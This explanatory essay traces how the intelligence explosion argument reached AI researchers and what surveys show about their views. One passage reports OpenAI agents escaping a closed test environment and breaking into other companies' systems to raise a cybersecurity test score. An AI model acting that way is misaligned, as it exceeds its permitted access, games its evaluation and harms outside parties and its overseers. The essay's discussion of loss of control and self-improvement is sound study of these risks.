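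The most recent evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic assessing how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR published the assessment in November 2026, and Patel cites it as evidence that AI is already speeding up progress dramatically at the frontier. But even an accurate measure of today's speedup would not be enough to determine r, which depends on how much more effort each further improvement takes. Chan and colleagues say that estimating r properly requires knowing how AI companies divide their spending among human staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI systems that do research. They want governments to consider making companies report these figures.

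## How did the argument reach researchers outside AI safety?

Most AI researchers never read the blogs and philosophy journals in which the argument developed. They could still come across it in a textbook, a report from their professional association, a newspaper, an open letter or, more recently, their own employer's plans. Some of these sources described Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, while others contained only a warning that AI might be dangerous.

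### A textbook and a sceptical panel

More future AI researchers have probably read Good's words in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* than anywhere else. More than a thousand universities have used the book. The third edition, from December 2009, quotes his passage on the ultraintelligent machine in a section on the ethics and risks of AI. The section gives about three and a half pages to the possibility that AI might end the human race, and a paragraph or two each to lost jobs, too much leisure and several other problems.

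Russell and Norvig did not accept Good's conclusion. They agreed that computing power and several other measures of technology were growing exponentially. But every earlier technology had eventually slowed down, and they thought it a leap to assume this one would continue to near-infinite growth. Students who read this far therefore met the argument with a short version of the doubt about its third premise, that the gains do not shrink too fast.

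Many students probably did not get this far, because the section is in the second-to-last chapter of a book of more than a thousand pages. In the fourth edition, from 2020, Russell and Norvig moved the risk of superhuman AI up to the first chapter, but used a different argument, comparing people with gorillas, whose future now depends on a more intelligent species. The comparison works just as well if superhuman machines arrive after centuries of ordinary engineering, so a student can learn why control might be difficult without hearing about the self-improvement loop.

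The argument reached some of the field's leaders directly in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. After several months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

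The panel read earlier writing about an intelligence explosion, which *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described as computers designing computers more intelligent than themselves. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a singularity, and a large-scale loss of control. They discussed an intelligence explosion alongside Ray Kurzweil's predictions and films about rebellious robots, as one of the radical views of futurists and science fiction authors. The group that considered these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, but some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds, so that technical work could show how likely each was.

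Horvitz and Selman did not explain why the members were sceptical, which makes the result hard to weigh. The members may have doubted that people would ever build a machine that could design machines, or they may have expected the gains to run out. The closest Horvitz and Selman came to giving a reason was to remark that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress would be a good reason to expect building such a machine to take a long time, but it has little bearing on what would happen afterwards.

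AAAI presented its panel's findings at a large international AI conference in 2009. Its page on the panel, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures: 2008-2009*, links to a *New York Times* article. The headline was "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", although most of the panel had not been very worried. AI researchers who read the report itself would have learned that the argument existed and that respected colleagues did not believe it.

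### Newspapers, a bestseller and two conferences

In May 2014, the *Independent*, a British newspaper, published an article by Stephen Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell. The film *Transcendence*, about a scientist whose mind continues inside a computer, prompted the article. They credited Good with realising in 1965 that superhuman machines could repeatedly improve their own design. They described this in one sentence and did not explain why the improvements would continue. They mainly complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the risks. In December, Hawking told the BBC that a full artificial intelligence could "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate". Headlines mostly used his other remark, that it could mean the end of the human race.

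Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in the summer of 2014 and became a bestseller. It was the fullest statement of the argument yet available to most people outside AI safety. Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended it. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject, and co-founded OpenAI at the end of 2015.

AI researchers were less enthusiastic. Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel and was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. By this comparison, the problem might arise one day but was not worth working on yet.

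Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, already believed that superhuman machines would be hard to control, but he thought they were more than fifty years away. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Raffi Khatchadourian described a conversation between Bostrom and Hinton at a scientific meeting in England. Hinton said that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and that governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He also told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

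According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the subject became more mainstream in 2014 and 2015. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found, brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet Bostrom, Musk and others who worried about the long term. The open letter from the meeting called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and more than 8,000 people signed it, including Yann LeCun of Facebook and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The letter does not mention an intelligence explosion, though an attached document on research priorities briefly mentions one as a possible subject for study. The signatures show that many researchers supported work on safety, but someone could sign without having heard of the argument or while rejecting it.

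The Future of Life Institute also published the slides of *Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?*, a talk by Bart Selman. He recalled that the AAAI panel had seen no urgent need for action and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. About five years later, he said, "a good fraction of AI researchers" had changed their minds. His main explanation was that computers were finally starting to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had built planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that some other system would supply information about their surroundings. Neural networks could now supply it. Companies were also investing more in the field than Selman had ever seen.

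Despite the title, the slides contain no argument for or against a machine that improves its own design. Selman said that results in their own field had changed his colleagues' minds about how fast AI was progressing. He saw no consensus about what to do, and did not expect a repeat of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. The DNA experiments had threatened the biologists themselves, and physical containment was an obvious first step.

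The institute held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar again. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least nine in ten of them, and more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers have signed the list. The twenty-second principle calls for strict safety and control measures for AI systems that could "recursively self-improve or self-replicate" and so rapidly increase in quality or quantity. It does not explain how this loop would work or how likely it is. A researcher could also support the principle as an easy precaution while believing that the loop would never happen.

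### Hinton, Bengio and the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought machines cleverer than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

He gave two main reasons in interviews that spring. One was what the new language models could do. Google's PaLM, for example, could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long regarded as a test of real understanding. The other came from his own attempts to make computers learn more like brains. He had assumed that imitating the brain more closely would work better, but began to suspect that digital networks already learned better. Thousands of copies of one network can study different material and then combine what they have learned, whereas people pass on knowledge slowly through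 language.

This second reason contradicts Yudkowsky's 2008 claim, made against Hanson, that AIs would find it hard to exchange what they learned. It supports Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 argument about the advantages of software minds. But it does not involve a machine that designs a better machine. People who followed Hinton's interviews would have heard that AI might soon surpass them and escape their control, but not necessarily that it might speed up its own development.

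Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, described a similar change in blog posts later in 2023. Some years earlier, he had read a book by Stuart Russell on controlling superhuman machines, but had thought such machines were too distant to affect his work. After ChatGPT, he shortened his estimate for superhuman AI from many decades to between five and twenty years. He also wrote that researchers in his position tend to look away from such arguments because nobody likes to think that their life's work may be harmful. According to a Future of Life Institute article on whether an intelligence explosion is close, he and Hinton both came to expect superintelligence in as little as five years.

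Hinton and Bengio were the first two names on a statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, the signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too. The statement didn't explain how AI might cause extinction, which helped people with different fears sign it together. But it also meant that researchers could read the best-known warning about AI without learning about the intelligence explosion argument.

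Later that year, the two men and 23 co-authors posted a longer paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. It listed the automation of AI research as one of several reasons to think that AI might outperform people in many important fields within a decade or two. Seven of the 25, including Hinton and Bengio, wrote the 2026 paper, which is entirely about that automation, with Alan Chan.

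### Forecasts, company plans and a workshop

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew attention back to the argument in June 2024 with a long online essay, *Situational Awareness*, which quotes Good and has a chapter on the intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner expected AI to be able to do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. He argued that companies could then run about a hundred million copies, which might fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He also answered the main objections, including the shortage of chips for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A reader who had never heard of Good could learn from the chapter how the loop was supposed to work and why it might fail.

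*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, and four co-authors, presents the same mechanism as a story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each AI system to speed up work on the next, and the story gives the size of the speedup at each stage. Like *Situational Awareness*, the scenario reached readers well beyond AI safety, and the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had read it. Vance's interest is better documented than that of ordinary AI researchers. The same group's forecast from November 2026, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

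AI companies were making the first steps of the argument part of their business plans. In 2023, OpenAI said it wanted to build an automated researcher to work on AI safety. In October 2025, Altman announced a goal of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic published an essay on its progress towards recursive self-improvement in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. Anthropic wrote in the essay that AI systems could not yet build their successors without people, but that this ability "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The company also supported a pause in AI development if well-resourced rivals in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

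Critics were not convinced that AI was about to start improving itself, according to a Scientific American headline. A company that sells AI has an interest in making its products sound powerful. But an announcement like this reaches the company's own staff whether or not outsiders believe it. Researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic could encounter the idea that AI would soon do AI research without reading Bostrom, because automating that research was their employer's goal.

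The subject also reached academic researchers under its technical name, recursive self-improvement. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop on it in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026. The organisers, who included Jürgen Schmidhuber, accepted 110 papers. ICLR described recursive self-improvement as "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems". Its examples include AI agents that rewrite their own code or prompts, and software that corrects a robot's controller while the robot is working.

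This is recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, which includes loops whose gains soon run out. On their page, the organisers ask for evidence that a system has really improved. They list safety as one of six themes, focusing on whether systems stay stable or get worse over time. Their short reading list includes Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but nothing by Good, and neither page mentions an intelligence explosion. Hundreds of researchers could therefore have worked on the loop without asking whether it would accelerate. Some may have been drawn to it for that reason, because an engineering problem is easier to test and publish than a forecast.

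### The 2026 letter and the paper by 22 authors

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. The agents were trying to raise their score on a test of cybersecurity skills. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach that he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training. He later said that the company might have to slow development to give society time to adapt.

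A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the American government. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk that capability development rapidly accelerates" beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked for an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It had 1,324 signatures by early August (Simon Willison, 2026).

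The letter contains the argument's starting point and its conclusion, though it does not use the term "intelligence explosion". No earlier open letter with comparable support had contained both. Fortune reported that one of the researchers' central concerns was how recursive self-improvement might interact with misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Ord describes the same danger, that an AI with the wrong goals could corrupt its successors.

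The list of signatories is less useful as evidence about AI researchers in general. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied it on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories and OpenAI 330, so about three-quarters came from these two companies. Google, a far larger company, had 191, and Meta had 62. Some signatories were recruiters or salespeople, and others already specialised in AI safety. The letter shows that concern about automated research was common among people who worked where it was happening, including some very senior scientists, but not what a typical university researcher thought.

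Two months later, on 28 September, Chan and colleagues published their paper. Many of its 22 authors were prominent scientists who had built their careers outside AI safety. They included Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Others, such as Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had studied the argument for years. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *"The window for action may close"*, reported that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers.

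Eric Horvitz was among them, and so was Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, who had also been on the 2009 panel. That year, Horvitz and Selman had described a group that was comfortable about the long term and wanted to reassure the public. As late as 2015, Horvitz told the BBC that he did not think people would lose control of AI. In the 2026 paper, he and his co-authors urge heads of government to prepare for an intelligence explosion and warn that humanity could lose control of superhuman systems. They don't claim that an explosion is certain, and a person could sign the paper and still think it unlikely, but they consider it likely enough to call for urgent preparation.

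The panel had associated the idea of an intelligence explosion with futurists and novelists, whereas Chan and colleagues begin by noting that "computer scientists have long theorized" about AI that designs better successors, and cite Good and Turing. They also do some of what a minority of the panel had asked for. They define an intelligence explosion, separate software improvements from hardware improvements, and set out which evidence would make an explosion more or less likely.

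Newspapers and news sites covered the paper widely. Bradley Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, explained the feedback loop and the obstacles that might stop it. Two research centres released the paper as a working paper, and it did not appear in an AI journal or at an AI conference, so many researchers probably heard of it through articles like Olson's or on social media. By November, Smith wrote that almost every discussion of AI safety he heard in San Francisco was about some kind of intelligence explosion.

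### Persuasion or experience?

Most of the routes conveyed only parts of the argument. The table shows whether each one described AI that improves AI, and whether it gave any reason to think the gains would continue, the premise the argument depends on most.

| Route | AI that improves AI | A reason why the gains would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, third edition | Yes, quoted from Good | No, and the authors doubted it |
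| Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | In one sentence | No |
| Article in the *Independent*, 2014 | In one sentence | No |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Yes | Yes |
| Puerto Rico letter, 2015 | Only in the attached document | No |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | In one principle | No |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | No | No |
| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| ICLR workshop description, 2026 | Yes | No |
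| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Yes, as the automation of AI research | No |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The texts that the most researchers signed are among those with the least reasoning. This is partly because open letters are meant to collect signatures, and every additional claim gives someone a reason not to sign. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many people had followed the argument.

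Hinton's case suggests that what researchers saw AI do mattered more than what they read. He had discussed the future of AI with Bostrom in 2015 and already doubted that people could control superhuman machines. By 2023 he had changed his estimate of when such machines would arrive, and he attributed the change to the AI models themselves and to his own research. Bengio's account is similar, and so is Selman's explanation of why opinions had shifted after 2009. Dong Jing (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported an October 2026 post in which Hinton said that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon.

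By then he had himself seen AI do research. In an interview that the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) summarised, he described giving GPT an idea he had thirty years earlier for an algorithm. The model designed the experiments, ran the code and reported the results within minutes, a cycle that would once have taken about a week. Huxiu noted that choosing the problem and interpreting the results still depended on his decades of experience. This is a small example of the speedup that the argument requires, but choosing problems and interpreting results might limit that speedup.

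In the comments under *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI gave the argument itself, comparing AI's ability to create better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, much as Yudkowsky had done in 2013. Other signatories wrote about what they had seen. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing what AI systems can do, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she revised her predictions.

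These accounts aren't fully reliable, because people don't always know why they changed their minds, and saying they were persuaded by evidence sounds better than saying a book frightened them. Experience also can't be the whole explanation. A programmer who watches AI write code learns that it is good at programming. To conclude that progress might accelerate, the programmer also has to consider what happens when the code is used in the next AI system, and Good's successors had worked that out.

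The argument also helped to bring about the AI systems that changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds. Some of the people who built those systems had come across it years earlier, when almost nobody else in AI took it seriously. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference. Altman was recommending Bostrom's book months before he helped to start OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT. These founders had other reasons for wanting to build powerful AI, and their companies might have existed without the argument.

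## How many AI researchers know the argument, and what do they make of it?

There is much better evidence about how many AI researchers accept the intelligence explosion argument than about how many have heard of it. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has three times described the argument to AI researchers and asked how likely it was to be correct. Their answers don't show how many already knew the argument, because a researcher can know it well and reject it, as most members of the 2009 AAAI panel did, or first read it in a questionnaire and find it convincing. Nobody seems to have asked a broad sample of researchers whether they had heard of an intelligence explosion. The 25 interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were not with a broad sample, because the interviewers chose people who worked at frontier labs or had published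 on recursive improvement.

### Ideas from the same literature

The closest substitutes are studies of whether researchers knew related ideas. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers about the future of AI and its risks. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted in 2021 to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. About 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of *AI alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests.

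The figure for alignment is more useful, because "AI safety" can mean anything from keeping self-driving cars from hitting cyclists to preventing human extinction. Writers on superintelligence use the word "alignment" constantly, so someone who had never heard it in 2022 had probably not read much of their recent work. That person could still have come across Good's loop elsewhere, such as in Russell and Norvig's textbook. The interviewees were also fairly young, averaging about 31, and Gates spoke to them months before ChatGPT appeared.

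A later survey measured familiarity more carefully. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew various technical terms. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Most of the people Field emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, and about one in ten replied. The terms included four from AI safety:

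- **AI alignment**, as defined above.
- **Scalable oversight**: methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people.
- **Instrumental convergence**: the tendency of intelligent systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as protecting themselves. Bostrom relied on this idea in *Superintelligence*.
- **Coherent extrapolated volition**: Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

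Respondents could say they had never heard of a term, had heard of it, knew a little about it, knew a fair amount, or knew it well. Field reported the figures in the outer columns below, and the middle column is the remainder.

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
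| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

At least 37% of the experts in Field's study had heard of instrumental convergence, since 21% knew it well or knew a fair amount about it and another 16% knew a little. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the other 63% had heard the term without knowing what it meant. Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it.

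Many respondents were also unfamiliar with terms from their own field. About 43% had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, and 41% with Markov random fields, although Field took both terms from machine learning courses at Stanford. Machine learning is now so large that a specialist in one area may never need the terms used in another. Still, respondents were less familiar with instrumental convergence than with either of these terms, and 70% of academics had little or no familiarity with it. The figure for the whole sample is lower partly because Field also recruited AI safety researchers through a fellowship.

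In an informal poll at NeurIPS in December 2024, one attendee asked people in the conference hall what AGI stood for. Of the 38 who answered, only 24 correctly said "artificial general intelligence", and one guessed "Amazon general intelligence". The term roughly means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and building one was the declared aim of OpenAI and DeepMind.

Another researcher found this hard to believe, and suspected that some people were dismissing a term they associated with hype. The pollster replied that those who said no had seemed confused, not dismissive. The sample was only 38 people, and even if they had been selected at random, the true share at the conference could easily have been anywhere from about 47% to 77%. The share who could have explained the argument was probably smaller, since someone can know what the letters stand for without knowing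 anything about self-improving machines.

The largest survey also suggests that most researchers had not thought hard about such questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. In October 2023, only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when machines might outperform people at everything, and about 10% said the same about the social effects of machines smarter than people.

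These studies suggest that between 2022 and 2024, fewer than half of machine learning researchers knew the main ideas of AI safety in any depth. Far more had probably come across the bare idea of an AI that improves itself, since novelists, journalists and a standard textbook had described it. Both shares have probably risen since then, because the letters and news coverage of 2026 came after all of these studies.

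### The question AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked respondents directly how likely they thought the argument was to be "broadly correct", with five answers to choose from. It presented the argument as one that other people had made. If AI systems did almost all research and development, better AI would speed up the development of technology in general, including AI itself. In less than five years, this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times). AI Impacts used the same wording again in 2022 and 2023.

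AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the full results for the first two surveys.

| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |
| **Total above 40%** | **51%** | **54%** |

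For 2023, Grace and colleagues published only a bar chart, with no figures for the bars. Its labels pair "quite likely" with 0–20% and "quite unlikely" with 81–100%, presumably by mistake, since the earlier questionnaires used the reverse scale. According to the caption, a majority again thought the argument at least about as likely as not to be correct. The median answer was an even chance in both 2022 and 2023.

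Researchers were less undecided than that median suggests. In 2022 only about one in five chose the middle answer, while 46% thought the argument unlikely to be correct and 33% thought it likely. The total of 54% does not show majority support, because it includes those who gave the argument about even odds. Some of them may have chosen that answer because they had no opinion and "don't know" was not an option.

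The question's wording also made the argument easier to accept in two ways. It began with "if", so respondents did not have to believe that AI systems would ever do nearly all research, and they had to judge only what the loop *could* do. But the question was about technology in general, and medicine or aviation is harder to speed up tenfold than AI software, because drug trials and test flights take time. A researcher who expected only AI progress to become ten times faster could have rejected the argument as stated, while still expecting an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

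AI Impacts summarized the argument for researchers in two sentences. The summary gave no reason to think that the gains would continue from one round to the next, which is the argument's most disputed premise, and did not mention that ideas may get harder to find. The researchers' answers are therefore first reactions, and do not show what they would think after hearing the best case on each side.

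### Why the median researcher did not expect an explosion

In two more questions, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that unaided machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Respondents then estimated how likely two developments were within two years and within thirty years of that point. The table shows the median answers, which were the same in 2022 and 2023.

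| Development | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

In 2016 the only different figure was the last one, which was 50%.

Grace and colleagues conclude from all three questions that the median respondent "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but thought it a serious possibility. The two-year figures are the main reason for this conclusion. If machines that could already beat people at every task, including AI research, set off an explosion of the kind Yudkowsky described, the effects should be obvious within two years, and the median respondent thought this unlikely.

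Respondents were less sceptical about what would happen within thirty years. Chalmers argued only that superintelligence would follow within decades of machines that surpass people, and the median respondent gave a similar outcome a 60% chance. Many researchers therefore seem to doubt the speed of the process more than how far it will eventually go.

The median respondent gave the argument an even chance of being right, but gave a dramatic acceleration within two years only a 20% chance. These answers are compatible, because someone can believe that a feedback loop could speed up progress within five years without believing that it will do so within two. A five-year probability would have shown more directly how many respondents expected an explosion, but AI Impacts did not ask for one.

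Researchers also thought that full automation of their own work was far off. In a 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave an even chance that machines could do every task within 40 years, and that they could fully replace an AI researcher within 50. Those answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do every task can also do AI research. In 2023, AI Impacts asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, and respondents named jobs in computing and mathematics most often. Someone with these expectations might find the argument plausible and still see no reason to think about it.

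After the launch of ChatGPT, researchers came to expect the starting point of an intelligence explosion much sooner, but there is no sign that they changed their minds about what would follow. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for the full automation of AI research moved about 22 years closer. The date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median answer about the explosion argument stayed the same, although there may have been smaller shifts, since each answer covered a range of about twenty percentage points.

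AI Impacts did not ask respondents why they doubted the argument, so the nearest evidence comes from 2016, when 74 researchers described what they thought people most often misunderstood about the risks of AI. Thirteen said that people underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress. Only five said that people wrongly expected sudden or surprising events. These researchers apparently worried more about exaggerated claims for existing AI than about the logic of self-improvement.

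In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers also said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 58% thought there was at least a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, so some must have held both views. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had the general public in mind when they answered the question about misunderstandings.

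### Critics of the surveys

When the 2023 results appeared, many headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from several people who thought the questions were slanted.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how AI would cause it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered extinction a real concern, and that at least one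 survey should include the question.

Dietterich's objection applies fully to the questions about what would happen two years and thirty years after high-level machine intelligence, since even someone who thought such machines impossible had to give a probability. It is weaker against the question about the explosion argument, because asking whether a conclusion follows from an assumption is a normal way to test an argument. Van Erven's complaint hardly affects that question, because the question describes the mechanism and how quickly it might work.

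Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has paid for a great deal of work on AI risk. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the case *against* expecting AI to cause extinction, and that the beliefs of people at AI Impacts were "more all over the place than people think". The funding is a reason to look closely at the choice of questions, but it cannot explain the answers. Other teams have also found substantial concern. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, conducted by Michael and colleagues and cited by Grace and colleagues, 36% of the 327 participants thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

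#### Who answered

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the sample. She said AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored the invitation herself, and said busy senior researchers were less likely to reply than junior ones or people keen to be heard.

Only 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2022 took its survey, and only 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues note that low response rates are normal for surveys of this size. To attract people without strong opinions, they paid participants $50 and described the subject vaguely in the invitation. They also used public information to compare 369 people who responded with 589 who did not.

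The comparison partly confirms Mitchell's suspicion. Researchers whose work had at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But this probably made little difference to the results, because 59% of those who did respond gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Respondents who had spent twenty years or more in their field were somewhat less worried, with 48% giving it at least that chance.

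Industry researchers were even more underrepresented. Their share of respondents was only 61% of their share of non-respondents. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers about extinction, but Grace and colleagues did not publish a comparison for the explosion argument. Companies have since automated much more of their research than universities have, so a survey today that reached few industry researchers would miss many of the people with the most direct experience of the loop.

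#### How much the wording changed the answers

The surveys contain the best evidence that researchers' views on these subjects are unstable. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of the respondents in how many years machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task. It asked the other half how likely this was within a given number of years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years.

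Asking about occupations instead of tasks had an even larger effect. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks by 2047, but all occupations only by 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

Grace and colleagues accept that effects of this size make any single answer a poor guide to the future. They defend the surveys by arguing that AI researchers are still among the people best placed to make an educated guess, and that average estimates can be more accurate than individual ones. Many respondents were probably forming an opinion as they answered, since someone with a settled view does not usually double an estimate when the question is reworded. This may be even more true of the explosion argument, which AI Impacts put to them in only one form.

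### What researchers have said since 2023

Newer surveys have asked about AI more generally. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, contrasts the replies with the public warnings about human extinction and concludes that researchers apparently are not concerned about it. This is consistent with AI Impacts' results, because a person who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about false information or lost jobs, which seem far more likely. But an open question shows what researchers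 think of without prompting, so it is a better test of whether they ordinarily think about an idea at all.

Opinion may have changed considerably since then. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. The questions were different, so the figures do not measure a trend precisely. Researchers can also want a slowdown because they worry about cyberattacks or unemployment, without believing that AI will set off an intelligence explosion.

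### Does knowing more make researchers more worried?

People in AI safety often assume their colleagues would be more concerned if they knew the arguments. Field found some support for this. Among respondents who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with its premises.

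The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight that well, so the 15% is about four people. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and taking catastrophic risks seriously was 0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the differences in opinion. Roughly one respondent in ten worked on AI safety. These people know the vocabulary because of their jobs, and many presumably chose those jobs because they were already worried. In a small survey, a few such people can produce a correlation even if reading about AI safety changed no one's mind.

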